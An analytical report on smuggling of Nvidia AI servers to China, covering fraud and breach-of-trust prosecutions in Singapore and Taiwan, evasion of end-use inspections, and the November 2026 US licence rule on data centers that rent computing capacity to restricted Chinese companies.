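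The servers came to Singapore from US suppliers and went on to Malaysia. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister said he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia.

Police accuse the three Aperia executives of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee. Both allegations are in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused the three suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

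Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the total at over US$390 million. Wei allegedly spent S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house worth S$55 million and received another S$3.2 million in his bank accounts. Together, those proceeds come to about US$32 million. At the 5 percent margin assumed earlier, a reseller's entire profit on US$390 million of sales would have been only about US$20 million. The comparison is rough, because the US$390 million figure predates the 2026 charges and may not cover the same orders.

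The latest charges concern a buyer further down the supply chain. Shi Bingzhe was an officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the purchases to between May 2024 and February 2025. On 13 November 2026, Shi was charged with 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026).

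Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, but they do not say he helped deceive the suppliers. Prosecutors can therefore prosecute a later buyer without proving that he took part in the deception, though they still have to prove the fraud.

Five people and six companies now face charges. Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told Alkhatib (2026, *Nvidia chips case*) that their clients will contest all the charges against them.

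### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore investigates only breaches of its own laws, the minister told parliament in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). But lying to a supplier in Singapore can be fraud under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the defendants dishonestly gave a supplier false information about who would use a server, but not that the server contained controlled chips, that its export required a US licence or that it reached China.

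The 917 servers could be strong evidence of this. According to Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the charge sheets cite a promise to pass the servers on only to the approved final recipient. Any sale to Superphi or NJ Global Financial would seem to break that promise, and Singapore police can get the invoices for such sales.

Wei could argue that Aperia did not lie, because it meant to use the servers and only later changed its plans. That might explain one resale, but it is unlikely to explain 41 in ten months. His lawyers have also asked for "regulatory flux" to be taken into account. Changes in US rules could affect whether a resale needed a licence, but they matter much less to whether Aperia intended to use the servers.

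Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get someone to act in a way they otherwise would not have. On that description, it matters whether the suppliers relied on what Aperia told them. Dell's compliance staff, for example, could testify that they would have refused the orders had they known about the resale. English law has punished dishonest statements since 2006 even if they fool nobody, and a Singapore court might read section 424B the same way. Even then, testimony from a supplier that it was deceived would make the case much easier to prove.

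Prosecutors would have a harder time if the supplier had a corrupt insider. If a salesman at the server maker knew that the customer would resell, the defence could argue that nobody had deceived the company. Prosecutors would have to reply that he had hidden the truth from the compliance staff who approved the order. Supermicro is an alleged victim in Singapore and the former employer of Liaw and Steven Chang, both charged in New York. The public charges don't connect either man to Aperia, but Supermicro's internal messages about these orders could help prosecutors or the defence.

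Shanmugam also raised the possibility that companies had lied to Singapore's own agencies in customs papers. The suppliers' beliefs would not matter in such a case, but prosecutors would have to prove where the servers went, probably with evidence from Malaysia. Customs began looking into such offences in February 2025. None of the charges police have described since then is for a customs offence.

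### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan's case grew out of a drugs investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. Prosecutors first asked to detain suspects in May 2026, in what Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling. On 24 August, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted eight men for breach of trust and forgery, and charged a ninth in a related case about money taken from a distributor, according to Lee and Blanchard's *Nine indicted over AI server exports*.

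The prosecutors' statement gives only surnames. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports who the men worked for and much of what they allegedly did.

| Defendant | Employer and position | Alleged role, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Nvidia Taiwan, distribution manager | Asked Nvidia to approve the order and said verification was complete |
| Lin | Supermicro Taiwan, sales manager | Agreed with his colleague Wang to share the proceeds |
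| Wang | Supermicro Taiwan, sales manager | Told a trader about the servers |
| Lu | Albatron, a Supermicro distributor, chief executive | Referred the seller to a Chinese buyer |
| Tsai | Chief Telecom, a data-center operator, project manager | – |
| Chen | Flying Tiger Technology, a server reseller, president | Made false statements to obtain servers for resale |
| Yu | Chance See International, a customs-clearance firm, head | – |
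| Wang | Long Wins, a trading company, head | Supplied details of another Chinese buyer |
| Ho | Quintai Electronics, head | Issued false invoices in the related case |

The Nvidia manager is not the Steven Chang in the New York case. A second man surnamed Chen, who ran Flying Tiger, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, and both Nvidia and Supermicro restricted their sale. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, had to document the end user and end use, and could not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site.

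Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a Chief Telecom data center in Taiwan that had too little electricity and bandwidth for them. At ten kilowatts each, the servers would need 1.3 megawatts before cooling, and B300 servers generally draw more than ten kilowatts. The defendants allegedly hid the shortage and had Chang tell Nvidia that the required verification was complete. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.

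Officially, two companies had checked the site, but both relied on staff in Taiwan, and prosecutors accuse people at both. An engineer from another Nvidia office could have made the visit and compared the site's electricity contract with the size of the order. After the sale, Flying Tiger received two servers first and the rest in two lots of 64, so Supermicro could have asked to see the first two running at Chief Telecom before it released any more.

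The alleged forgeries include end-user documents stating that the servers would be installed in Taiwan. The Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網 also reports a fictitious lease, and its article *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* also lists forged customs papers.

After the first two servers arrived, the original buyer couldn't pay, and Lu allegedly referred Flying Tiger to a Chinese buyer. Those two and the first lot of 64 went to Chinese buyers in three batches, with 50 of the servers going through Indonesia. Eight from the second lot went through Japan and Hong Kong, bringing the total in China to 74. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities with the other 56, which were supposedly going to a company in Japan, and the authorities seized them.

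The fugitive Chen allegedly received more than US$21.2 million from the resale. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) describes a similar sum, over NT$600 million, as profit. The US$21.2 million comes to about US$286,000 per server, slightly more than the full price EarthMade paid for each of the 27 servers it ordered in 2024. A smuggler making that much can afford to share the profits with people at several companies.

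### Breach of trust and forgery

None of the reported charges in Taiwan is an export-control offence. One of them, breach of trust, applies to someone who manages another's affairs, violates their duty for gain and causes a loss. The charge fits the insiders because Chang owed a duty to Nvidia, and Lin and Wang owed one to Supermicro. The outsiders presumably face it as accomplices.

The loss may be harder to prove, since Supermicro was selling its servers rather than giving them away. Prosecutors seem to have anticipated this objection, because they say the scheme increased the companies' compliance costs. Forgery is easier to prove in this respect because a false document only has to be capable of harming somebody.

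Lin, Lu and Ho also face the heaviest charge in the case, aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, which protects investors in listed companies. The charge concerns money from the distributor, Albatron, rather than the servers in China. Ho allegedly issued four false invoices to hide the movement of illicit proceeds, and about NT$39 million (US$1.2 million) left Albatron as a result. The charge carries three to ten years in prison, compared with a maximum of five for ordinary breach of trust.

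Albatron itself has paid little so far. The Taipei Exchange, where its shares trade, imposed a NT$1 million penalty (about US$32,000) for serious failings in the company's sales and purchasing controls, according to 三立新聞網's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰*.

### What each country can reach

| | United States | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling | Fraud, money laundering | Breach of trust, forgery |
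| Alleged victim | The government | The supplier | The employer, and those who relied on false papers |
| Must prosecutors prove a breach of US export rules? | Yes, for export-control charges | No | No |
| Longest prison term | 20 years for an export violation | 20 years for fraud | 10 years for aggravated breach of trust |

US export rules apply to a server wherever it goes, but American agents can't search an office in Taipei without Taiwan's help. On 29 June 2026 Taiwanese investigators searched 12 places, including Supermicro's Taiwan office, Albatron and Chief Telecom, according to TechNews' *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026). They could question the salesman, the distributor and the data-center employee within days of each other and compare their answers. They also obtained 56 servers, whose serial numbers should match Supermicro's sales records.

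Steven Chang, who worked in the same Taiwan office, is not among the nine. If he is in Taiwan, the authorities there could question him or charge him under local law. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so the US indictment alone may never bring him before a court.

Singapore's main advantage is its reach over companies, bank accounts and property. Police traced payments to Wei's house and barred its sale. They can also question staff at Dell's Singapore branch, which the charges name as a victim, and keep a foreign suspect in the country for a time. They held the passport of Megaspeed's Alice Huang for eight months, but eventually found too little evidence to charge her over the company's declarations.

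The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes obstacles to the investigation. Police needed records from the United States and from the countries where the servers went, but Supermicro gave "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 have produced little. Six other people under investigation have stayed out of Singapore since February 2025.

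A company has more reason to help investigators who can search its office. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) reports that Supermicro has claimed it cooperated. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that the company also says it is cooperating fully in Taiwan and is not under investigation there.

US prosecutors could do much to close the gap, because they can subpoena Supermicro's records at home and have already done so for their own inquiry. They may be withholding material to protect the New York trial, but this could hurt Singapore's fraud cases. Singapore also seems to have given the United States little information on request. In April 2026 Shanmugam said that the United States had not approached Singapore about any local involvement in the March indictment. In November the two governments agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed (Garekar,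 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

Singapore, Taiwan and the United States cannot compel the buyers in China to appear in court. But if a suspect has fled to a third country, Singaporean or Taiwanese charges may be more useful than US ones, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places. Fraud and forgery are crimes almost everywhere, while exporting a server without an American licence often is not.

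## Hardware removed after an inspection

Instead of trying to fool an inspector with dummy servers, a data-center operator can show real ones, let the inspector test them, and send them to China afterwards. In December 2025, reporters described such a case, with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as the end user. Inspectors can detect the removal only by returning, and the US government has few people to send.

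### How an end-use check works

BIS makes most end-use checks after the goods have arrived and a few before it licenses the export. A specialist uses shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to choose which transactions to check. Once BIS has approved the choice, an export control officer, a BIS official based at an embassy or consulate abroad, usually makes the visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes this procedure and covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

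The host generally knows the officer is coming. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the US embassy. The audit gives no standard notice period. An American official has no power to enter a building in Malaysia, so the visit needs the operator's cooperation.

A government that doesn't want an inspection can ignore the request. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, 60 days of such inaction puts the company on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to supply, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Another 60 days can lead to the stricter Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. An operator could therefore have about four months to move hardware before being added to the Entity List.

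BIS can also penalise a company that itself obstructs checks. In September 2025, it added the Indian company AR Sales to the Entity List for diverting or trying to divert goods to Russia. BIS also cited "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" that had prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

The exporter may learn of a check before the officer travels, because BIS specialists ask it for invoices and shipping papers to use during the visit. If a salesman there is part of the scheme, he can learn from that request which customer to warn. BIS could send the request to the compliance department and ask about a dozen customers at once, so that nobody at the company could tell which one it planned to visit.

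Each check covers a single export transaction, which may be a small part of what the operator has bought. The officer tries to account for the goods in that shipment and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying with the rules, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. A favorable rating needs no further action. One specialist looked for shipments that were 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years, by which time an AI server may be near the end of its useful life.

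An officer has to compare the hardware on site with what an earlier visitor saw to discover a removal. Gaps in BIS's files would often have made that difficult. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the bureau's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but they could not find even the officer's trip report for seven checks.

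The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025, which works out to about 135 checks per officer in a year, across all kinds of controlled goods. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

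Counts of export control officers from 2026 differ. At a hearing in February, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove spoke of "only 11 export control officers", according to Lokmat Times. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the 40 extra posts as export control officers, so the existing 25 probably are too. BIS may have hired quickly between February and July, or some of the 25 posts may be vacant.

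The inspector general also found that checks cover less than 1 percent of the items the United States exports each year. BIS fairly objected that most exports are outside its authority and that many others, such as farm goods, carry little risk. The share of overseas AI data centers that an officer has visited would be a more useful figure, but neither side gave it.

### The report about DeepSeek

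*DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (The Information, 2025) reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The sources said that smugglers sent the chips to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the equipment into China in pieces.

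Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that the servers were removed after companies that develop server equipment had inspected them. Tom's Hardware says the data centers were in Southeast Asia and the inspectors were contractors sent by the server makers to confirm the installation and compliance with export rules. The suppliers were therefore responsible for the check that failed, and BIS officers apparently had no part in it. The Decoder adds that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain. All three outlets were relaying The Information's story, so they do not confirm it independently.

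Nvidia replied that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" about "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip, as quoted in PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?*. Nvidia was describing what it had heard by December 2025, and did not deny that the smuggling had happened. Three months later, prosecutors accused the Supermicro defendants of filling warehouses with thousands of replicas, which weakens Nvidia's argument that such a scheme is far-fetched. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the allegation in public.

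Official documents from 2026 do little to settle the matter. In a July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Reuters report that the United States had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms it considered security risks. The concern about DeepSeek might relate to its chips, its models or its customers. In his prepared testimony that month, Kessler listed the Supermicro-linked indictment among BIS's successes but did not mention DeepSeek.

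There is better evidence that Blackwell chips can reach China by other routes. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 servers with Blackwell B300 chips got there on false papers. The claim that servers were removed from finished data centers is plausible, but so far it is based on one news organisation's reporting, which relies on six anonymous sources.

The scheme would have needed actual buildings with a power supply. If "several thousand" means 4,000 chips, they would fill 500 servers and draw about five megawatts, not counting cooling. A smaller hall could have been enough if the operator filled and emptied it several times. A server maker that kept a running total of deliveries to each address would notice when it had delivered more servers than the building could power, and could ask where the earlier ones had gone.

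### How long a removal can go unnoticed

The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 about smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The inspector would have seen the wrong hardware, as in the December 2025 warehouse inspection. In the DeepSeek account, the inspectors could have switched on every server and checked every GPU's number without finding anything wrong, and their report would have been accurate until the servers left.

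When hardware is removed after an inspection, the interval between visits matters more than the quality of each one. Suppose a site is inspected once every 12 months, and the servers are equally likely to be removed at any time between visits. On average, they will have been gone for six months when the next inspector arrives. For any fixed interval *T*, the average is *T*/2, so monthly visits would reduce it to about 15 days.

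An operator who knows the inspection schedule can gain much more time by emptying the hall the day after a visit, which leaves almost the whole interval until the next inspection.

| Check | Average time gone, random removal | Time gone, removal just after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Visit every 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Visit every month | 15 days | 30 days |
| Daily report, alarm at the first one missed | 12 hours | 1 day |
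| Daily report, alarm after seven missed in a row | 6.5 days | 7 days |

Servers go offline during repairs and power cuts, so raising an alarm at the first missed report would produce many false alarms. If 1 percent of a site's 1,000 servers were down on an ordinary day, there would be ten false alarms to investigate. Waiting a week before raising the alarm would eliminate most of these and still detect removed servers far sooner than a monthly visit. These figures assume the reports are honest and somebody acts on them at once.

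Unannounced visits help because the operator doesn't know how long it has until the next one. If inspectors come once a year on average, an operator that empties the hall just after a visit still has an average of 12 months before the next, however inspectors choose the dates. But if there is a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, there is a 23 percent chance that an inspector comes within three months and a 35 percent chance that nobody comes for a year.

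By the time an inspector finds empty racks, the servers are probably in China, so early discovery mostly protects later deliveries. An operator that receives 100 servers a month and immediately ships them on could divert about 1,200 between annual visits, worth about $340 million at the price EarthMade paid in 2024. With monthly visits, it would lose its supplier after diverting about 100, worth $28 million.

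BIS could not visit many sites every month. Monthly visits to 150 data centers would take 1,800 checks a year, nearly as many as BIS made worldwide for all goods in fiscal 2025. An officer who makes 135 checks a year could cover only 11 sites monthly, even with no other checks to make.

A cheaper option is for suppliers to make each new delivery conditional on a return visit. In the DeepSeek account, the contractors apparently came once, when the servers were new, and a supplier that never returns may never learn that the servers were removed. A second visit a few months later would have cost little for an order of this size. With the operator's consent, the supplier could also ask the electricity company for monthly consumption figures. An operator can run other equipment to keep the figures up, but a drop from five megawatts to almost nothing is reason to follow up.

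### Resale of installed servers

Operators also sell used servers for ordinary reasons, such as replacing old GPUs with more efficient ones or losing the customers who rented the servers. If an operator goes out of business, its lenders may sell the equipment. An inspector who finds an empty rack needs to know whether the hardware was sold lawfully.

Suppose 100 servers are missing and the operator produces an invoice made out to a company in Bangkok. If the officer can't establish where the servers are, the officer should rate the check "unverified". Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 94 were rated unverified and 38 unfavourable. BIS is supposed to put the parties to an unverified check on an internal watch list within days. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS took more than a year to do this in 23 of the 94 cases and never did it in 15. BIS blamed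 the workload from the Russia sanctions. Such delays could give an operator with a doubtful invoice plenty of time before it is put on the list.

BIS's November 2026 rule makes some resales easier to check. A Malaysian operator could previously sell its servers to most other Malaysian companies without a licence. BIS now requires a licence for sales to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator who claims to have resold servers within those countries since then should be able to show a licence or a report.

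A sale from Malaysia to Japan generally falls outside the new country requirement. Japan was also the stated destination of the 56 servers that Taiwan seized, so a buyer's address in a trusted country does not alone prove that a resale is genuine.

A useful record would track the hardware to its next site. It should list each GPU by serial number, because smugglers can remove the GPUs and leave the server's chassis in the rack. The operator would enter the sale before the hardware left the building, naming the buyer, the carrier, the new address and the licence, or the reason no licence was needed. The buyer would switch the servers on at the new site and report the GPUs' serial numbers from there. Nvidia and the server makers already have the serial numbers from the original sale, so they could supply the first entries.

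If the operator had filed the sale to Bangkok this way and the sale was genuine, Thai customs would have an import entry, and 800 GPUs with the listed numbers would soon respond from the new address. If none had responded after 30 days, investigators would have a buyer and a carrier to question about a month after the reported sale.

A seller and a buyer working together could both make false entries. An inspector could compare these with the customs entry and the carrier's delivery record, which come from other people, and could test a random sample of GPUs at the new site. The sample would matter more for a resale within one country, which leaves no customs entry.

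Broken GPUs would need an entry too, because an operator could otherwise report working ones as scrap and sell them. The server maker could keep each entry open until the operator returned the failed board, much as companies already do with warranty replacements.

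## Data centers that rent computing capacity to restricted companies

A data-center operator can also leave every server in its rack and rent it to a company that couldn't lawfully buy it. This diverts no hardware, so the serial numbers match the supplier's list, the GPUs respond from the right address, and an officer on an end-use check would have good reason to rate the site "favorable". US export controls mostly didn't cover such rentals until November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence for the larger ones. To enforce that requirement, BIS must identify the tenants, and the operator holds most of the records.

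### Why the chip's location doesn't settle the matter

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They reportedly rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center. The Journal saw no apparent breach of any law, according to Asia Times.

A perfect location check would have found all 300 servers in Malaysia, where they were supposed to be. The engineers wanted the trained model, which is far easier to move than a server. A trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single drive. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removes that category from the regulations.

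By renting, a Chinese company gets working machines with the supplier's support and avoids paying a smuggler's markup. The main drawback is that someone else can switch the machines off. This helps the US government, because an operator can end a rental in a day, while a server in Shenzhen is hard to recover. However, ending a rental doesn't take back any model the tenant has already trained.

The practice had become common among the largest Chinese firms by late 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The report's sources said training had moved steadily offshore since April 2025, when the United States tightened its export controls.

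### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger rental in March 2026. According to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026), ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. Aolani buys the machines from Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, so Aolani would own the hardware and rent it to ByteDance. The hardware would cost about US$2.5 billion, a figure also reported in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

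These numbers work out to 72 chips per system, so the machines are probably racks rather than ordinary eight-GPU servers. The price works out to about $5 million per rack. At roughly 120 kilowatts each, all 500 would draw about 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. The Journal described a plan and cited unnamed people, so some of the racks may never have arrived.

Every sale in this chain could be honest. Aivres sells to a real cloud company, the racks go to Malaysia and stay there, and ByteDance never takes possession of a chip. BIS's 2025 guidance made it a red flag if a cloud provider couldn't confirm that its users were headquartered outside China, so a seller had to ask about the provider's customers. But on the usual reading of the rules in March 2026, learning that ByteDance would rent the machines did not make the sale illegal.

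The New York Times later examined the whole region, using investment filings, trade records and industry data. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises its findings. The Times counted 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. By the end of September, American investors, including public pension funds, had put almost $7.5 billion into Chinese-linked firms that build, equip or run data centers there. The Times noted that this funding was legal.

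The financing of Bridge Data Centres shows how openly this business worked. The American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish Bridge in 2017, and Bridge's backers include California's public pension fund. Bridge opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, and in 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion in loans from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Lenders normally want to see the leases before committing that much money, because the rent repays the loan, so Bridge's banks probably know a good deal about its tenants. BIS could ask licence applicants to let their lenders confirm who is renting.

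### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS created a licence requirement based on how the chips are used, which applies in every country, and another based on their destination, which applies in five countries.

| | Rental control (§ 744.24) | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centers anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Knowledge that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies | Sending covered chips to one of these countries, or transferring them within it |
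| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the transaction is reported |

A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the sender knows at the time that they will go into a data center that directly or indirectly provides this much capacity to restricted companies. For example, a server maker that sells to a data center in Tokyo needs a licence if it knows that the operator will rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, even though Japan is not one of the five countries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

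BIS's rules also cover data centers that change their business after the chips arrive. If an operator in Johor bought 1,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, lost those customers and offered the chips to a company in Shenzhen, it would need a licence before the company began renting them. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale, as with a second-hand buyer. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with only a small share of US content.

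Capacity at several sites counts together if they are linked data centers, meaning the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor and Batam would probably qualify if they ran one tenant's jobs as a single cluster, but belonging to the same company would not be enough.

Operators whose rentals began before the rule have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue the service without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens their later purchases but imposes no immediate penalty, probably because the rule regulates exports and transfers, and a tenant that carries on as before causes neither. The threat could still be serious for an operator like Aolani, which would need newer chips in a year or two to stay competitive, but it would be much weaker for one that had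 already bought everything it needed.

The five-country licence requirement applies whoever the tenants are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. A Malaysian hospital chain that wants Nvidia servers for its own use now needs a licence, while an American cloud company operating in Malaysia doesn't, provided the sale is reported. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and BIS has posted instructions for them.

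This exclusion doesn't cover § 744.24. An American company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent ByteDance more computing capacity than the threshold. An American owner has the same commercial reasons as any other owner to rent to a well-funded Chinese customer, so the monthly reports would be more useful to BIS if they listed the largest tenants as well as the hardware.

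### How many chips reach the threshold

An operator adds up the TPP (speed times bit length) of all the chips that restricted companies can access and compares the total with the threshold of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them total 11,994,592, just under the threshold, and 759 exceed it.

The TPP calculation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses the published speed without sparsity, a technique that skips zeros and doubles the advertised number. In an eight-GPU server, a B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 36,000 (4,500 × 8). The version in 72-GPU racks does about 5,000 trillion, for a TPP of 40,000.

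| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Complete machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 eight-GPU servers |
| B200 in an eight-GPU server | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers |
| B200 in a 72-GPU rack | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |

Five racks would need only about 600 kilowatts before cooling. BIS's 2025 guidance recommended a closer look at sites able to run ten megawatts or more, so a hall far too small to draw that scrutiny could host a rental that needs a licence. If the engineers' 300 servers had held eight H100s each, they would have reached about three times the threshold.

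ByteDance's 36,000 chips would exceed it 120 times over. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), they equal about 91,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2025. That estimate excludes remote access, so a single lawful rental could have added that much computing power. Counting only smuggled hardware therefore greatly understates China's access to AI chips.

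The new threshold is about 1.5 percent of the quota that an earlier US plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have given each country in its middle tier. That quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The licensing threshold still leaves room for serious work, because it limits the chips' total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, but not how long a tenant may use them. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The same training would take about five months on 758 H100s. Matching the best current models takes far more computing power than V3 did, but a patient tenant could still do a lot of useful research without needing a licence.

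### What an operator must learn about its tenants

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns the customer and who will use the machines, rather than rely on a registered address alone.

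Suppose a two-year-old Singaporean company wants to rent 800 H100s in Johor for three years. Its registration papers show that a British Virgin Islands company owns all its shares, but not where the ultimate parent is headquartered. To find that out, the operator would have to ask for the British Virgin Islands company's ownership papers. If those show a parent headquartered in Hong Kong, the tenancy needs a licence.

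The case is harder when a Chinese citizen personally owns the Singaporean company. A person is not a parent company, so the operator would have to look at where the business is really run. It could ask where the senior managers work, who can approve payments and who negotiated the lease. None of these facts is conclusive, but a Singaporean company whose directors can't discuss its computing needs is probably renting for somebody else.

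C4ADS lists opaque corporate ownership as one way China obtains restricted chips, and uses Megaspeed as its example. Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer, according to the Times investigation. A data-center operator might have learned this by asking its tenant for customer contracts as well as share registers.

The tenant may also be reselling capacity. A broker in Singapore can lease 800 H100s and rent them out by the hour to companies in Beijing. Because § 744.24 covers indirect access, the operator needs to know about the broker's customers too. The practical solution is a contract that requires the broker to name every customer above a certain size and lets an auditor check the accounts. BIS imposed a similar duty in January 2026, when it made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition for sending certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026).

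Most of this evidence passes through the operator's sales office, which wants the tenant. A manager who knows that the real customer is in Shenzhen can enter the Singaporean company's name, file its papers and stop asking. BIS could compare his tenant list with several things he doesn't control:

- The bank that receives the rent knows which account it came from, and can often see who funded that account.
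- A lender to the operator may have its own copy of the lease.
- A large tenant's annual accounts may disclose long leases and payments to cloud companies.
- The network provider can see how much data goes to China, though not what it contains, and a tenant can route the traffic through another country.

Payments are probably the best place to start an investigation. Renting thousands of GPUs costs tens of millions of dollars a year, which a small company in Singapore can't pay unless someone else sends it the money.

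### Recommender systems

An operator may rent any amount of capacity to a restricted company for a commercial recommender system, software that picks the next video or product to show a user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption avoids disrupting shopping and social media sites that use data centers in the region, but the operator has to know how its tenant uses the chips.

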